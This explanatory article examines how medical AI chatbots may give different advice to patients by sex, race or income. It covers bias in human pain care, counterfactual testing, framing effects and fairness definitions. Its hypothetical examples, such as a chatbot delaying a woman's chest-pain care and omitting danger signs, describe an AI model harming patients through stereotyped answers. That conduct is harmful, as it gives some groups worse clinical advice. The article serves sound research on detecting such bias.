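# Fairness and demographic variation in medical AI answers: when adapting style to the patient becomes clinical harm

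## How medical AI answers come to differ between patients

Medical AI systems answer health questions in ordinary language and help clinicians triage patients, reply to them and write about them. They can answer the same clinical question differently depending on the patient's sex, race, age or income, or on how the patient writes. Some of this variation is useful, such as explaining a blood test in simpler words to someone who has never had one, but some can leave one group of patients with worse medical advice than another.

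Suppose a man and a woman, both 52 and alike in every other respect, send a chatbot the same message: "I've had a tight feeling in my chest on and off since this morning. It comes on when I climb the stairs and goes when I sit down. Should I be worried?" The chatbot has information about each person's sex. The man gets a brisk answer that names angina (chest pain from a heart muscle short of blood) as a possible cause, lists the signs that call for an ambulance, and tells him to get emergency care today. The woman's answer opens with sympathy and uses shorter words. It spends most of its length on stress and muscle strain, lists no danger signs, and suggests that she book an appointment this week.

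The sympathy and shorter words in the woman's answer look harmless, and she may well prefer them, but the sympathy is more of a concern if it comes from an assumption that a woman with a tight chest is probably just anxious. The delay is dangerous because new chest tightness on exertion can be the start of a heart attack in either sex. Leaving out the danger signs is also dangerous, since she can't act on a warning she never got. Putting angina first for the man is harder to judge. Heart disease is more common among men of 52 than among women of the same age, so someone could defend that difference.

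### The systems and the people who use them

A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, produces text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing. The model predicts each next piece, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The developers then train it to answer questions usefully, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. When a message comes in, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

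The model chooses each word based on all the text before it, including whatever the software has supplied about the patient. The word "woman" can therefore shift the probability of every word that follows, even though no programmer wrote a rule about women. The software also usually picks words with some randomness, so one person who sends the same message twice may get two different answers.

The public mostly uses these models as chatbots. Clinicians can also use them to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends, to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and to help with triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, note that tools for documentation, triage and decision support now include such models. Patients may be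 unable to tell when a model was involved in their care. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them.

Public use of AI chatbots for health information has grown fast. In 2024, 17% of US adults told KFF, a health-policy research organisation, that they used them for this purpose at least once a month. By June 2026 the figure was 29% (KFF, 2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center that same month and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026)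 reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

Some products now use more than the typed question to produce an answer. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated service that lets users connect their own health information (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Researchers have since tested the service's triage advice. In July, the company opened a revised version to US users. With the user's permission, it can draw on medical records, lab results, medications and Apple Health data when it answers.

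Use of chatbots for health varies by race, ethnicity and income. Kikuchi and colleagues found it among 56% of Asian adults (English speakers only), 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of white adults. It is also higher among people with upper incomes (48%) than among those with lower incomes (28%). Lower-income people who do use AI may still be especially exposed to harm from a bad answer, because some use it when they can't afford a provider. In a February and March poll by KFF (2026), about a third of people with household incomes under $40,000 who had used AI for health advice gave not being able to afford a provider as a major reason. Of all those who had asked about their physical health, only 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, who could have caught a wrong answer about urgency.

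### Stated, inferred and stored information

A model can vary its answer with a patient's demographic group only if something in its input points to that group, or seems to. Either someone states the group, the model infers it, or the software has stored it from earlier conversations.

The simplest way for demographic details to reach a medical AI is for someone to state them. A patient writes that she is a 34-year-old Black woman, or a doctor pastes in a note whose first line gives age, sex and race. Good care often requires these details. For example, no one can sensibly weigh the causes of pelvic pain without knowing whether the patient might be pregnant.

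Models can infer a patient's demographics from hints. A first name suggests a sex and often an ethnicity, while spelling, dialect and vocabulary suggest schooling or a first language. Young and Matthews point out that in real clinical notes, the demographic signal often comes from a name. They also give a reason to treat names and labels separately. Developers train models to respond carefully when race or sex is mentioned explicitly, so a label such as "Black patient" may prompt a guarded answer that a name alone would not. This hypothesis needs testing, but it means we can't assume that a model that behaves well with a label will also behave well with a name.

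Models can guess at a user's demographics from very slight hints. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with no demographic content and asked them to guess who had written each one. For a question about what to know before going on a cruise, the guess was a white, well-off, well-educated woman from a city. The justifications included women's supposed fondness for planning holidays, the higher share of white people among cruise passengers, and the closeness of cities to cruise terminals. Nothing in the question supports this profile, and a careful human reader would decline to guess. Panda and colleagues attribute the guesses to population-level patterns that the models learned in training. Because the experiment told the models to speculate, it can't show how often they do so unprompted, but it does show that they have these associations to draw on. Health questions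 tend to contain much stronger hints, as when somebody asks about sickle cell disease or how to make insulin last until payday.

Storage is the route that a user is most likely to forget. Many chatbots keep notes from past conversations and put the relevant ones in front of the model along with the new message. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can create such memories from health conversations, though not directly from connected medical records, and that users can turn memory off. Suppose the woman with the tight chest asked about hot flushes last spring and about panic attacks the year before. This morning she mentioned neither her sex nor her nerves, yet both may now sit in the text from which the model works. The panic attacks are a real part of her history and a doctor would want to hear of them. They could also tilt the answer towards anxiety on a day when the trouble is her heart. (Stored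 profiles raise questions of privacy as well, which belong with the remedies.)

In practice the routes overlap. A hospital record may include the patient's sex, a name that hints at ethnicity and a summary of earlier visits. Deleting the patient's race from the record may therefore still leave the model with information about it.

### What human text carries over

Information about a patient's group can change a model's answer because the model has learned associations with that group from human writing. That writing records how people have treated each other, including in hospitals.

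Pain is a well-documented example. It has no objective marker, so a clinician has to interpret what the patient reports and does. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of emergency-room patients with broken arms or legs. In that study, 57% of Black patients received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. In another study it cites, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

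To look for a cause, Hoffman and colleagues then gave 222 white medical students and residents two written cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain and recommend treatment. Participants also rated how true they thought 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people were. Eleven of the statements were false. One was that Black people have thicker skin than white people, which 40% of the first-year students and 25% of the residents thought at least possibly true. About half of all participants thought this of at least one false statement. Participants who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who held few of them rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment. The study found an association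 between the beliefs and the ratings, but it can't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings.

The other four statements on the list were true. One, that white people are less likely to have a stroke, is a claim about a base rate, meaning how common a condition is in a group before anyone knows anything about the individual. The claim about men and heart disease in the opening example is another. Base rates have a proper place in diagnosis, but a language model encounters true and false claims in the same form, as sentences that link a group to a bodily trait. Next-word prediction separates the stroke figures from the myth about skin only by how often each appears and in what context.

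The disparity in care from human clinicians has also changed. *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures* (Jehle, Paul and colleagues, 2024) examined records from 57 US healthcare organisations, matching Black and white emergency patients by age and gender.

| Period | Black patients given opioids | White patients given opioids |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| 2008–2013 | 19.5% | 24.6% |
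| 2013–2018 | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 2018–2023 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| 2021–2023 | 45.0% | 44.8% |

Jehle and colleagues found no significant gap by the last of these periods, but their data came largely from academic centres and recorded only whether a patient received any of the drug, not the dose. The finding also may not hold for other kinds of pain. In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, Jarman, Hwang and colleagues (2022) studied abdominal pain at a single hospital in 2019 and 2020 and found that non-white patients were still 27 to 38% less likely than white patients to receive an opioid. One possible reason for the difference is that a broken thigh bone shows on an X-ray, which leaves less to the clinician's discretion than abdominal pain does.

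A language model can reproduce a gap in care even after the gap has closed. If practice improves in 2021, the notes, case reports and forum posts from 2005 still exist, and a model trained on all of them learns from both periods. Young and Matthews also worry about scale. A single model may give the same skewed judgement in every clinic that uses it, so its bias lacks the contrast with colleagues' habits that can expose one doctor's bias.

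None of this determines the direction in which a given model will err. The same training text includes Hoffman's paper and a large literature that condemns the undertreatment of Black patients, and later training may counteract the older pattern or overcorrect for it. The record of human care gives a reason to look for a difference and a guess about its direction, but the model has to be tested to find out.

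### How to compare two answers

Hospital records make a poor test, because patients who differ in race usually differ in other ways too. Hoffman's study avoids this problem by using vignettes, which are short written patient cases for testing a clinician or a model. In a stricter design, called a counterfactual test, the tester runs the same case again with only one feature of the patient changed, then compares the answers. Labour economists did something similar when they sent employers otherwise identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the call-backs.

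Changing only the patient's identity in a case works better for testing models than for testing people. A doctor who reads the same case twice in an afternoon, once with a Black patient and once with a white one, will notice and guess the purpose. A model with its memory feature off starts each run afresh. Young and Matthews could therefore present every pain case under eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and compare each identity with a white man on the same case. The method loses some realism, since a tidy vignette is very different from what a frightened person types.

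The two chest-tightness answers are the smallest possible counterfactual test, one case run once for each sex, and would prove very little on their own. The model picks its words partly at random, so on a second try the woman might have got the brisk answer and the man the gentle one. A tester first has to measure how often the model changes its answer when the identical prompt is run again. This rate is the noise floor, and a difference between the man's and the woman's answers is evidence that sex affected them only if it exceeds that rate.

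## Separating wording, medical content and clinical judgement

Two answers to the same question often differ in several ways at once, which a single verdict on the pair would hide. The first step is therefore to classify each difference as one of wording, medical content or clinical judgement.

Wording is how an answer is expressed, including its vocabulary, length, warmth, formality and examples. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" differ only in wording. Medical content is the information in an answer, such as causes, risks, thresholds, warning signs and next steps. If one chemotherapy patient is told that a temperature above 38°C is an emergency and another is told only to "watch for fever", they have received different content. Clinical judgement covers the diagnosis, the urgency, the choice of tests and treatment, and the assessment of how serious the need is. "Go to hospital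 tonight" and "book an appointment this week" are different judgements, even if the explanations around them are identical.

The seriousness of a need is easy to misfile, because it can look like a choice of adjective. Suppose an AI tool drafts referral letters for two patients who both rate their pain at eight out of ten and can't sleep. One letter has "severe pain" and the other "some discomfort". A clinic that orders its waiting list by severity will see the patient with "severe pain" sooner. The adjective is a rating that somebody will act on, so it belongs under clinical judgement. (Whether a description also demeans the patient is a separate matter of tone.)

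The two chest-tightness answers described earlier differ in wording, medical content and clinical judgement. The sympathy and shorter words in the woman's answer are differences in wording. The danger signs, which only the man's answer included, are a difference in content. The woman's answer also put stress ahead of angina and advised an appointment this week instead of emergency care today, which are differences in judgement.

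### Comparing two replies item by item

A fluent, friendly reply can seem complete when it isn't, so it is safer to list the clinical items in each reply and compare the lists.

Take the 52-year-old's message again, and suppose the model sends one patient a plain reply:

"Please take this seriously. Tightness that comes on the stairs and goes when you sit down can mean your heart isn't getting enough blood. That's angina, and when it's new it can lead to a heart attack. It could also be a strained muscle, but nobody can tell which it is from a message. Go to the emergency department today, and don't drive yourself. They'll do a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage. Until then, rest. Call an ambulance if the tightness lasts more than five minutes after you sit down, if it spreads to your arm, neck or jaw, or if you feel sweaty, sick or breathless. While you wait for the ambulance,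 chew an aspirin unless you're allergic. If the hospital sends you home, see your own doctor within a week."

Another patient gets a technical reply:

"New exertional chest tightness relieved by rest suggests new-onset angina, which can precede myocardial infarction. A musculoskeletal cause is possible but needs in-person assessment. Attend an emergency department today for an ECG and troponin measurement, and do not drive. Avoid exertion meanwhile. Call an ambulance if symptoms persist beyond five minutes at rest, if they radiate to the arm, neck or jaw, or if diaphoresis, nausea or dyspnoea occurs. While waiting for it, chew aspirin unless allergic. If discharged, arrange primary-care review within seven days."

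| Item | Plain reply | Technical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions considered | Angina, heart attack, strained muscle | Angina, myocardial infarction, musculoskeletal cause |
| Urgency | Emergency department today, not driving | Emergency department today, not driving |
| Tests | Heart tracing, blood test for heart damage | ECG, troponin |
| Treatment | Rest; aspirin while waiting for an ambulance | Avoid exertion; aspirin while waiting for an ambulance |
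| Warning signs | Over five minutes at rest; spread to arm, neck or jaw; sweating; feeling sick; breathlessness | Over five minutes at rest; radiation to arm, neck or jaw; diaphoresis; nausea; dyspnoea |
| Time to follow-up | Own doctor within a week | Primary care within seven days |

Every row matches, so the replies differ only in wording, even though they sound very different. Matching the rows takes some medical knowledge. For example, "a blood test for heart damage" and "troponin" count as one item because a doctor would order the same test for both.

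Suppose we delete the clause "if the tightness lasts more than five minutes after you sit down" from the plain reply. The reply is just as warm and still reads well, and five of the six rows still match. But a patient who is waiting for a lift to hospital, and still feels the tightness after twenty minutes in a chair, is no longer told to call an ambulance. The replies now differ in medical content as well as wording. If the edit had instead changed "today" to "this week", they would have differed in clinical judgement.

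*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of whether two texts have the same meaning, requiring each to follow from the other. The study examined whether models answer medical exam questions consistently when only the phrasing changes, so it first had to show that the rewordings kept the meaning intact. A language model produced 2,000 rewordings under instructions to keep every clinical fact. Three other language models, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, checked each pair in both directions, and at least two had to agree. The study avoided measures of overall similarity because they can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the check and 1,761 remained after a clinician's audit.

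The rule can also sort differences between answers. The full plain reply implies everything in the shortened version, but the shortened version doesn't imply the full one because it omits the instruction about persistent tightness. When implication runs in only one direction like this, something has been left out. When one answer says to go to the emergency department today and another says to book an appointment this week, neither instruction implies the other.

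Comparing two replies with each other can't reveal an item that both omit. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *MIRA*, a set of tests for health answers, by scoring each answer for completeness against a reference checklist for its question. They mark an answer down for missing or weakened medical content, but not for accessible wording. They found missing or weakened content more often when the question used less medical language.

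### When the same facts lead to different choices

Two patients can receive answers that match on every checklist item and still not get the same help. A patient who doesn't know that "diaphoresis" means sweating has, for practical purposes, not received a warning that uses the word. The categories are not independent, because wording affects what readers understand and therefore what they do.

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) gave the classic demonstration in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

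| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Subtracting the number of survivors from 100 gives the number of deaths, so the two descriptions pass the mutual-implication test. Yet all three populations found surgery more attractive when the figures described survival. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shift, known as a framing effect, to people feeling that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero is a bigger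 gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

A more recent replication suggests a simpler cause, a misreading of the death figures. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, gave the same problem to 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects in Milan. The effect was even larger: 81.3% chose surgery after reading about survival, against 20.0% after reading about death. But several students complained that the numbers were wrong, because they had added the 10, 32 and 66 deaths from surgery and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The 66 already included the earlier deaths.

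Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the text so that 10 patients die during treatment, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. Among new participants who read this version, 73.3% chose surgery when outcomes were described as survival and 71.1% when they were described as deaths, so the framing effect nearly disappeared. In a further experiment, 430 people read only about deaths. Of those given the original format, 51.8% thought the figures were wrong and 17.0% chose surgery. Of those given the "more" format, 11.4% thought the figures were wrong and 68.5% chose surgery.

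Many of the people who switched to radiation may therefore have done so because they misread how many patients die. An item-by-item comparison would have found no difference between the two texts. Macchi and Zulato accept that other explanations are possible, and misreading the death counts can't account for everything that McNeil and colleagues found. More people also chose surgery when the text named the treatments, and when it gave life expectancy instead of probabilities.

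The evidence that framing changes real behaviour is much weaker. Cochrane's evidence review *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words* pooled 35 studies with 16,342 participants and concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on health consumers' behaviour. However, only one of its comparisons between positive and negative descriptions measured behaviour, and its searches stopped in October 2007. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied 100 actual decisions about further treatment for breast cancer. They expected patients who heard negatively framed outcomes to choose more aggressive treatment, but found no significant association.

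One possible reason is that a patient in a clinic can ask questions and hear the same risk described in several ways, which weakens the effect of any one sentence. KFF found that many people who rely on a chatbot don't follow up with a provider, so they may lack that protection.

A short written message from a doctor, which AI tools can now draft, is closer to a chatbot's answer. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026) asked 195 US adults to imagine being 60 with a sore knee and a scan showing a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint. Everyone saw the same scan report, followed by a specialist's message in one of three styles. Among those whose message used the language of damage, 73.8% preferred an injection or surgery, compared with 53.7% of those who got neutral language. Guidelines favour treating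 such tears without surgery, so the harsher wording pushed people towards care they probably didn't need. The participants were online workers with an average age of 34, nearly all graduates, and the size of the effect could be quite different among real knee patients.

Giving people more medical information may reduce the influence of a single word. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) varied a label and the accompanying information separately in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*. Australian men aged 50 or over imagined a low-risk finding in their own prostate, and women imagined one in their partner's. The label was "cancer", "neoplasm" (an abnormal growth) or "lesion" (an area of abnormal tissue). Half the participants read only a short description of the options. The other half also saw the chances of erectile, bladder and bowel problems, and of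 the disease having spread after 15 years. Experts recommend monitoring for such findings. The table gives the percentage of participants who preferred surgery or radiation to monitoring.

| Label | Men, brief information | Men, detailed information | Women, brief information | Women, detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Neoplasm | 12.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
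| Lesion | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% |

Among women given brief information, calling the condition a "lesion" instead of "cancer" reduced the preference for surgery or radiation by 11.6 percentage points. Among women given detailed information, the word made no clear difference. The labels had small and uncertain effects on men, whether the information was brief or detailed. The choices were hypothetical, and "lesion" is a broader term that includes many conditions other than cancer, so a patient who hears it instead of "cancer" also gets less information.

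When replies differ in wording, testers therefore also need to check what readers understand and do. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, separates three things that studies often confuse: how serious a patient thinks the condition is, how well the patient feels they have understood it, and whether they can explain it correctly. Only the last shows that the patient understood. A tester could show the plain and technical replies to people like those who would receive them, then ask what they would do, by when, and what would make them call an ambulance. If readers of the technical reply can't name sweating as a warning sign, the wording has had the same effect as leaving that sign out.

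Identical wording for everybody isn't automatically the fair choice. Xanthos describes an online experiment in which 803 people read either an original brain-scan report or a version simplified by AI. Average comprehension was 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version. The gain is small, but it suggests that changing the wording can help readers understand the same information.

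### Hard cases

Some differences fit more than one category. A cautious reviewer would put these in the category with the more serious consequences, because a difference classed as wording may get only a quick look.

"See a doctor" and "see a doctor today" differ by one word, so a similarity measure would score them as nearly the same. But "today" sets the urgency, which is a clinical judgement. Although "see a doctor" gives no timing, a reader with chest tightness will probably take it to mean that there's no hurry. If one patient is told "today" and another isn't, the tester should record a difference in urgency.

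Hedges need more care, because the same word can express uncertainty or politeness. In "this might be angina", the hedge expresses a probability, so changing it to "this is probably angina" changes the diagnosis. Alkaeed and colleagues treated exam questions the same way, telling their reviewers to reject any rewording that altered the level of certainty. In "you might want to go to the emergency department today", the hedge is only polite, but some readers will take it as permission to stay at home. A tester can ask a clinician to read each reply and record how likely angina is and how soon the patient should go, according to the reply. Different estimates mean that the replies differ in clinical judgement. If the estimates match, the hedge is a matter of wording, and the tester still has to check whether patients read it as the clinician did.

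Reassurance can be wording, medical content or clinical judgement. "That sounds frightening" is wording. "Most people who get treatment for angina live with it for years" is medical content, because it makes a claim about the outlook that could be true or false. "It's probably nothing serious" is a judgement about the diagnosis and the need for care, even if it is kindly worded. Xanthos warns that relief from anxiety may do a patient little good if it leaves them believing that they need no further assessment. A patient may also think one normal test result rules out every cause of a symptom when it has ruled out only one. Researchers know little about how reassurance works. A review that Xanthos cites found that only one of 46 trials had asked patients directly how reassured they felt.

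The order of options counts as wording if the lists are otherwise identical and nothing suggests a ranking. Order can still affect how people respond. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, a trial about very premature babies, 220 participants watched an optimistic and a pessimistic video and said which they preferred. The estimated preference for the optimistic video was 96% when it came second and 82% when it came first. Readers may also reasonably assume that a list of possible diagnoses starts with the most likely one. If the reply to a man lists angina first and the reply to a woman lists muscle strain first, the tester should treat the order as a clinical judgement unless the replies make clear that the lists are unranked.

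Rewording a statistic can remove information while seeming to change only the style. "This drug halves your risk" sounds like a simpler version of "this drug cuts your risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000". Readers can't recover the full figures from the short version, which would also be true of a fall from 40% to 20%, so by the mutual-implication rule it has lost medical content. Patients who read only the short version can't tell whether the benefit is worth the side effects. A separate Cochrane review, on statistical formats, advises against giving relative figures alone because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

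## Deciding when different treatment is unfair

Sorting a difference doesn't settle whether it is unfair. Two hypothetical patients, Denise and Ruth, are both Black and both send the message about chest tightness. Both get the plain reply, which differs only in wording from the technical reply that other patients get. Denise gets it because her record states her race and the model associates Black patients with difficulty reading medical text, while Ruth gets it because she added "please explain it simply" to her message.

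Most people would object to Denise's reply and not to Ruth's, even though the two are identical. It is hard to say exactly why, especially if we make the assumptions about Denise's case that most favour the model. Suppose the generalisation is accurate, and Black patients in her country do have more trouble with medical text on average. Suppose also that Denise understands the reply, gets to hospital in time and never learns why she got it.

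### Treating like cases alike

One answer is that people who are alike in the relevant respects should get the same treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of fairness measures, links this idea to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula for systems that classify people, such as one that decides who sees which credit card advertisement:

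$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two people, and $M$ is the system, which assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. Two people's probabilities may differ only as much as the people differ in ways that matter to the task.

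Suppose Claire, who is white, sends the same message as Denise. The model has an 80% chance of sending the plain reply to Denise and a 30% chance of sending it to Claire, and otherwise sends the technical one. One of the measures Dwork and colleagues use for $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If race doesn't affect how to explain chest pain, $d$ is 0 for these two women and the gap is unfair. Ruth's request is a relevant difference, so $d$ between her and Claire could be close to 1, and almost any gap would be acceptable. Comparing probabilities also suits language models, because their answers vary between runs.

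The result depends on who sets $d$ and how. Dwork and colleagues call justifying that choice one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want $d$ to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They mention a cardiology project that matches patients by heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports, but note that it doesn't yet supply the measure they need. A developer who thought that race was good evidence of how much a patient understands could set $d$ between Denise and Claire at 0.5, and the model would pass. We therefore need a separate argument to decide whether race is relevant.

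The formula also allows a system to ignore Ruth's need for a plain reply. If everyone gets the technical reply, the left side is zero, which always satisfies the formula. The same is true if everyone gets an equally bad answer, which is a form of levelling down. Dwork and colleagues handle usefulness separately, by looking for the system with the smallest loss among those that meet the fairness condition, so Ruth gets her plain reply only if the designers count her confusion as a loss.

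### Imagining the same patient with a different race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with an imagined version of herself instead of with somebody else. They call a system counterfactually fair if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every output $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. Here $a$ is the person's actual value of a protected characteristic, such as her race, and $x$ is everything else we observe about her. $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the system's output with the characteristic set to $a$, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is its output with the characteristic set to $a'$. The output can also depend on background factors that nobody observes, which stay the same on both sides. In words, given what we know about this patient, each possible answer must be as likely as it would have been if her race had been different.

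The calculation needs a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, with an equation for each effect. The analyst infers the background factors from what is known about the patient, sets her race to the other value, and works out the consequences, including the system's answer. Anything that race affects may change too, so this is a larger change than the single edit in a counterfactual test.

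Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show why hiding race from a system isn't enough to make it fair. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also buy more red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them without ever using race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the calculation removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then separate a taste for red from aggressive driving. Dialect could cause the same problem in medicine. If Black patients use a dialect more often but understand medical text just as well as other patients, a model that simplifies its replies to anyone who writes in that dialect will simplify them more often for Black patients, for no good reason.

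Denise's reply fails this definition, since a white Denise would probably have received the technical version. Whether Ruth's reply passes depends on why she asked for it. If she would have made the same request whatever her race, the reply passes. But underfunded, segregated schools may have left her less comfortable with medical language. In that case, a white Ruth would have gone to a better school, made no request and received the technical reply. Because the two replies differ, the definition counts the reply Ruth asked for as unfair, which is hard to accept.

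Clinical facts raise the same problem. Puddifoot notes in *Stereotyping Patients* (2019) that race in the United States affects income, housing and health care, which in turn affect health. If race has contributed to a patient's high blood pressure in this way, advice that takes account of her blood pressure will usually fail the definition too. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the definition that permit some effects of race and exclude others. A variant could permit the effect through blood pressure, or through Ruth's request, but someone must first decide which effects are acceptable, which is largely the question the definition was meant to answer.

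A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else about her life fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument about sex, using a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram shows sex affecting the choice of department, and both affecting admission. It assumes that an analyst can change a person's sex and its social consequences separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a society, and that without them the category would lose the meaning that makes discrimination wrong.

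Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is a social construction but think it can still be a cause. They compare it with colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that redness causes the pecking, even though we can only change an object from red to blue by changing its particular shade, such as from crimson to cyan. In the same way, we change race by changing the more specific features that make it up, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. This makes the calculation possible again, but the analyst has to list those features. People who disagree about race will disagree about the list, and Mossé and colleagues accept that different lists can lead to different verdicts about whether discrimination occurred.

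Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that even a successful calculation wouldn't be enough to show discrimination. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so it requires a moral theory of what is fair as well as a finding about causes.

Part of this problem is easier for a language model. The model has only text to go on, so a tester can change "Black" to "white" in Denise's record and measure exactly how that word affects the answer. The tester should report the result as the effect of a stated race, not of race itself. If the same record mentions that Denise went to a historically Black university, the edited version describes a white woman with an unusual history, and the model may respond to that too. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*,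 point out that anyone using counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their similarity to the real one. Testers should therefore state exactly which words they changed.

### When fairness requires noticing a difference

Both formulas treat a difference between groups as suspect by default. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) think that this approach has gone too far. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and classed 32 as favouring models that ignore group differences. But the right answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, a US shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab.

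Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the rest. Four benchmarks are descriptive and ask questions that facts can settle, such as which religious groups could claim asylum from a given country. The other four are normative, and their answers depend on stated values, such as the view that a harmful assumption is worse when it matches a stereotype.

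Models receive two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of cases in which the model drew a distinction it shouldn't have. A model that gets 600 of the 1,000 distinction questions right, and wrongly distinguishes on 200 questions that don't call for a distinction, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness.

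Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests scored nearly perfectly on them but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness, but models also drew more distinctions where none belonged.

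These low scores could mean that the models don't recognise when group differences matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation, that models fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. The researchers tested ten models, some of them released in 2026, on the four normative benchmarks. They asked each model to say whether group membership mattered in the situation before answering the question. This method gave higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

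Zhang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for units whose activity was linked to each kind of answer. In six of the seven, the default activity leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of scenarios. Switching off the units linked to noticing differences lowered difference awareness far more than switching off the same number of units chosen at random. This supports the idea that the models have some ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

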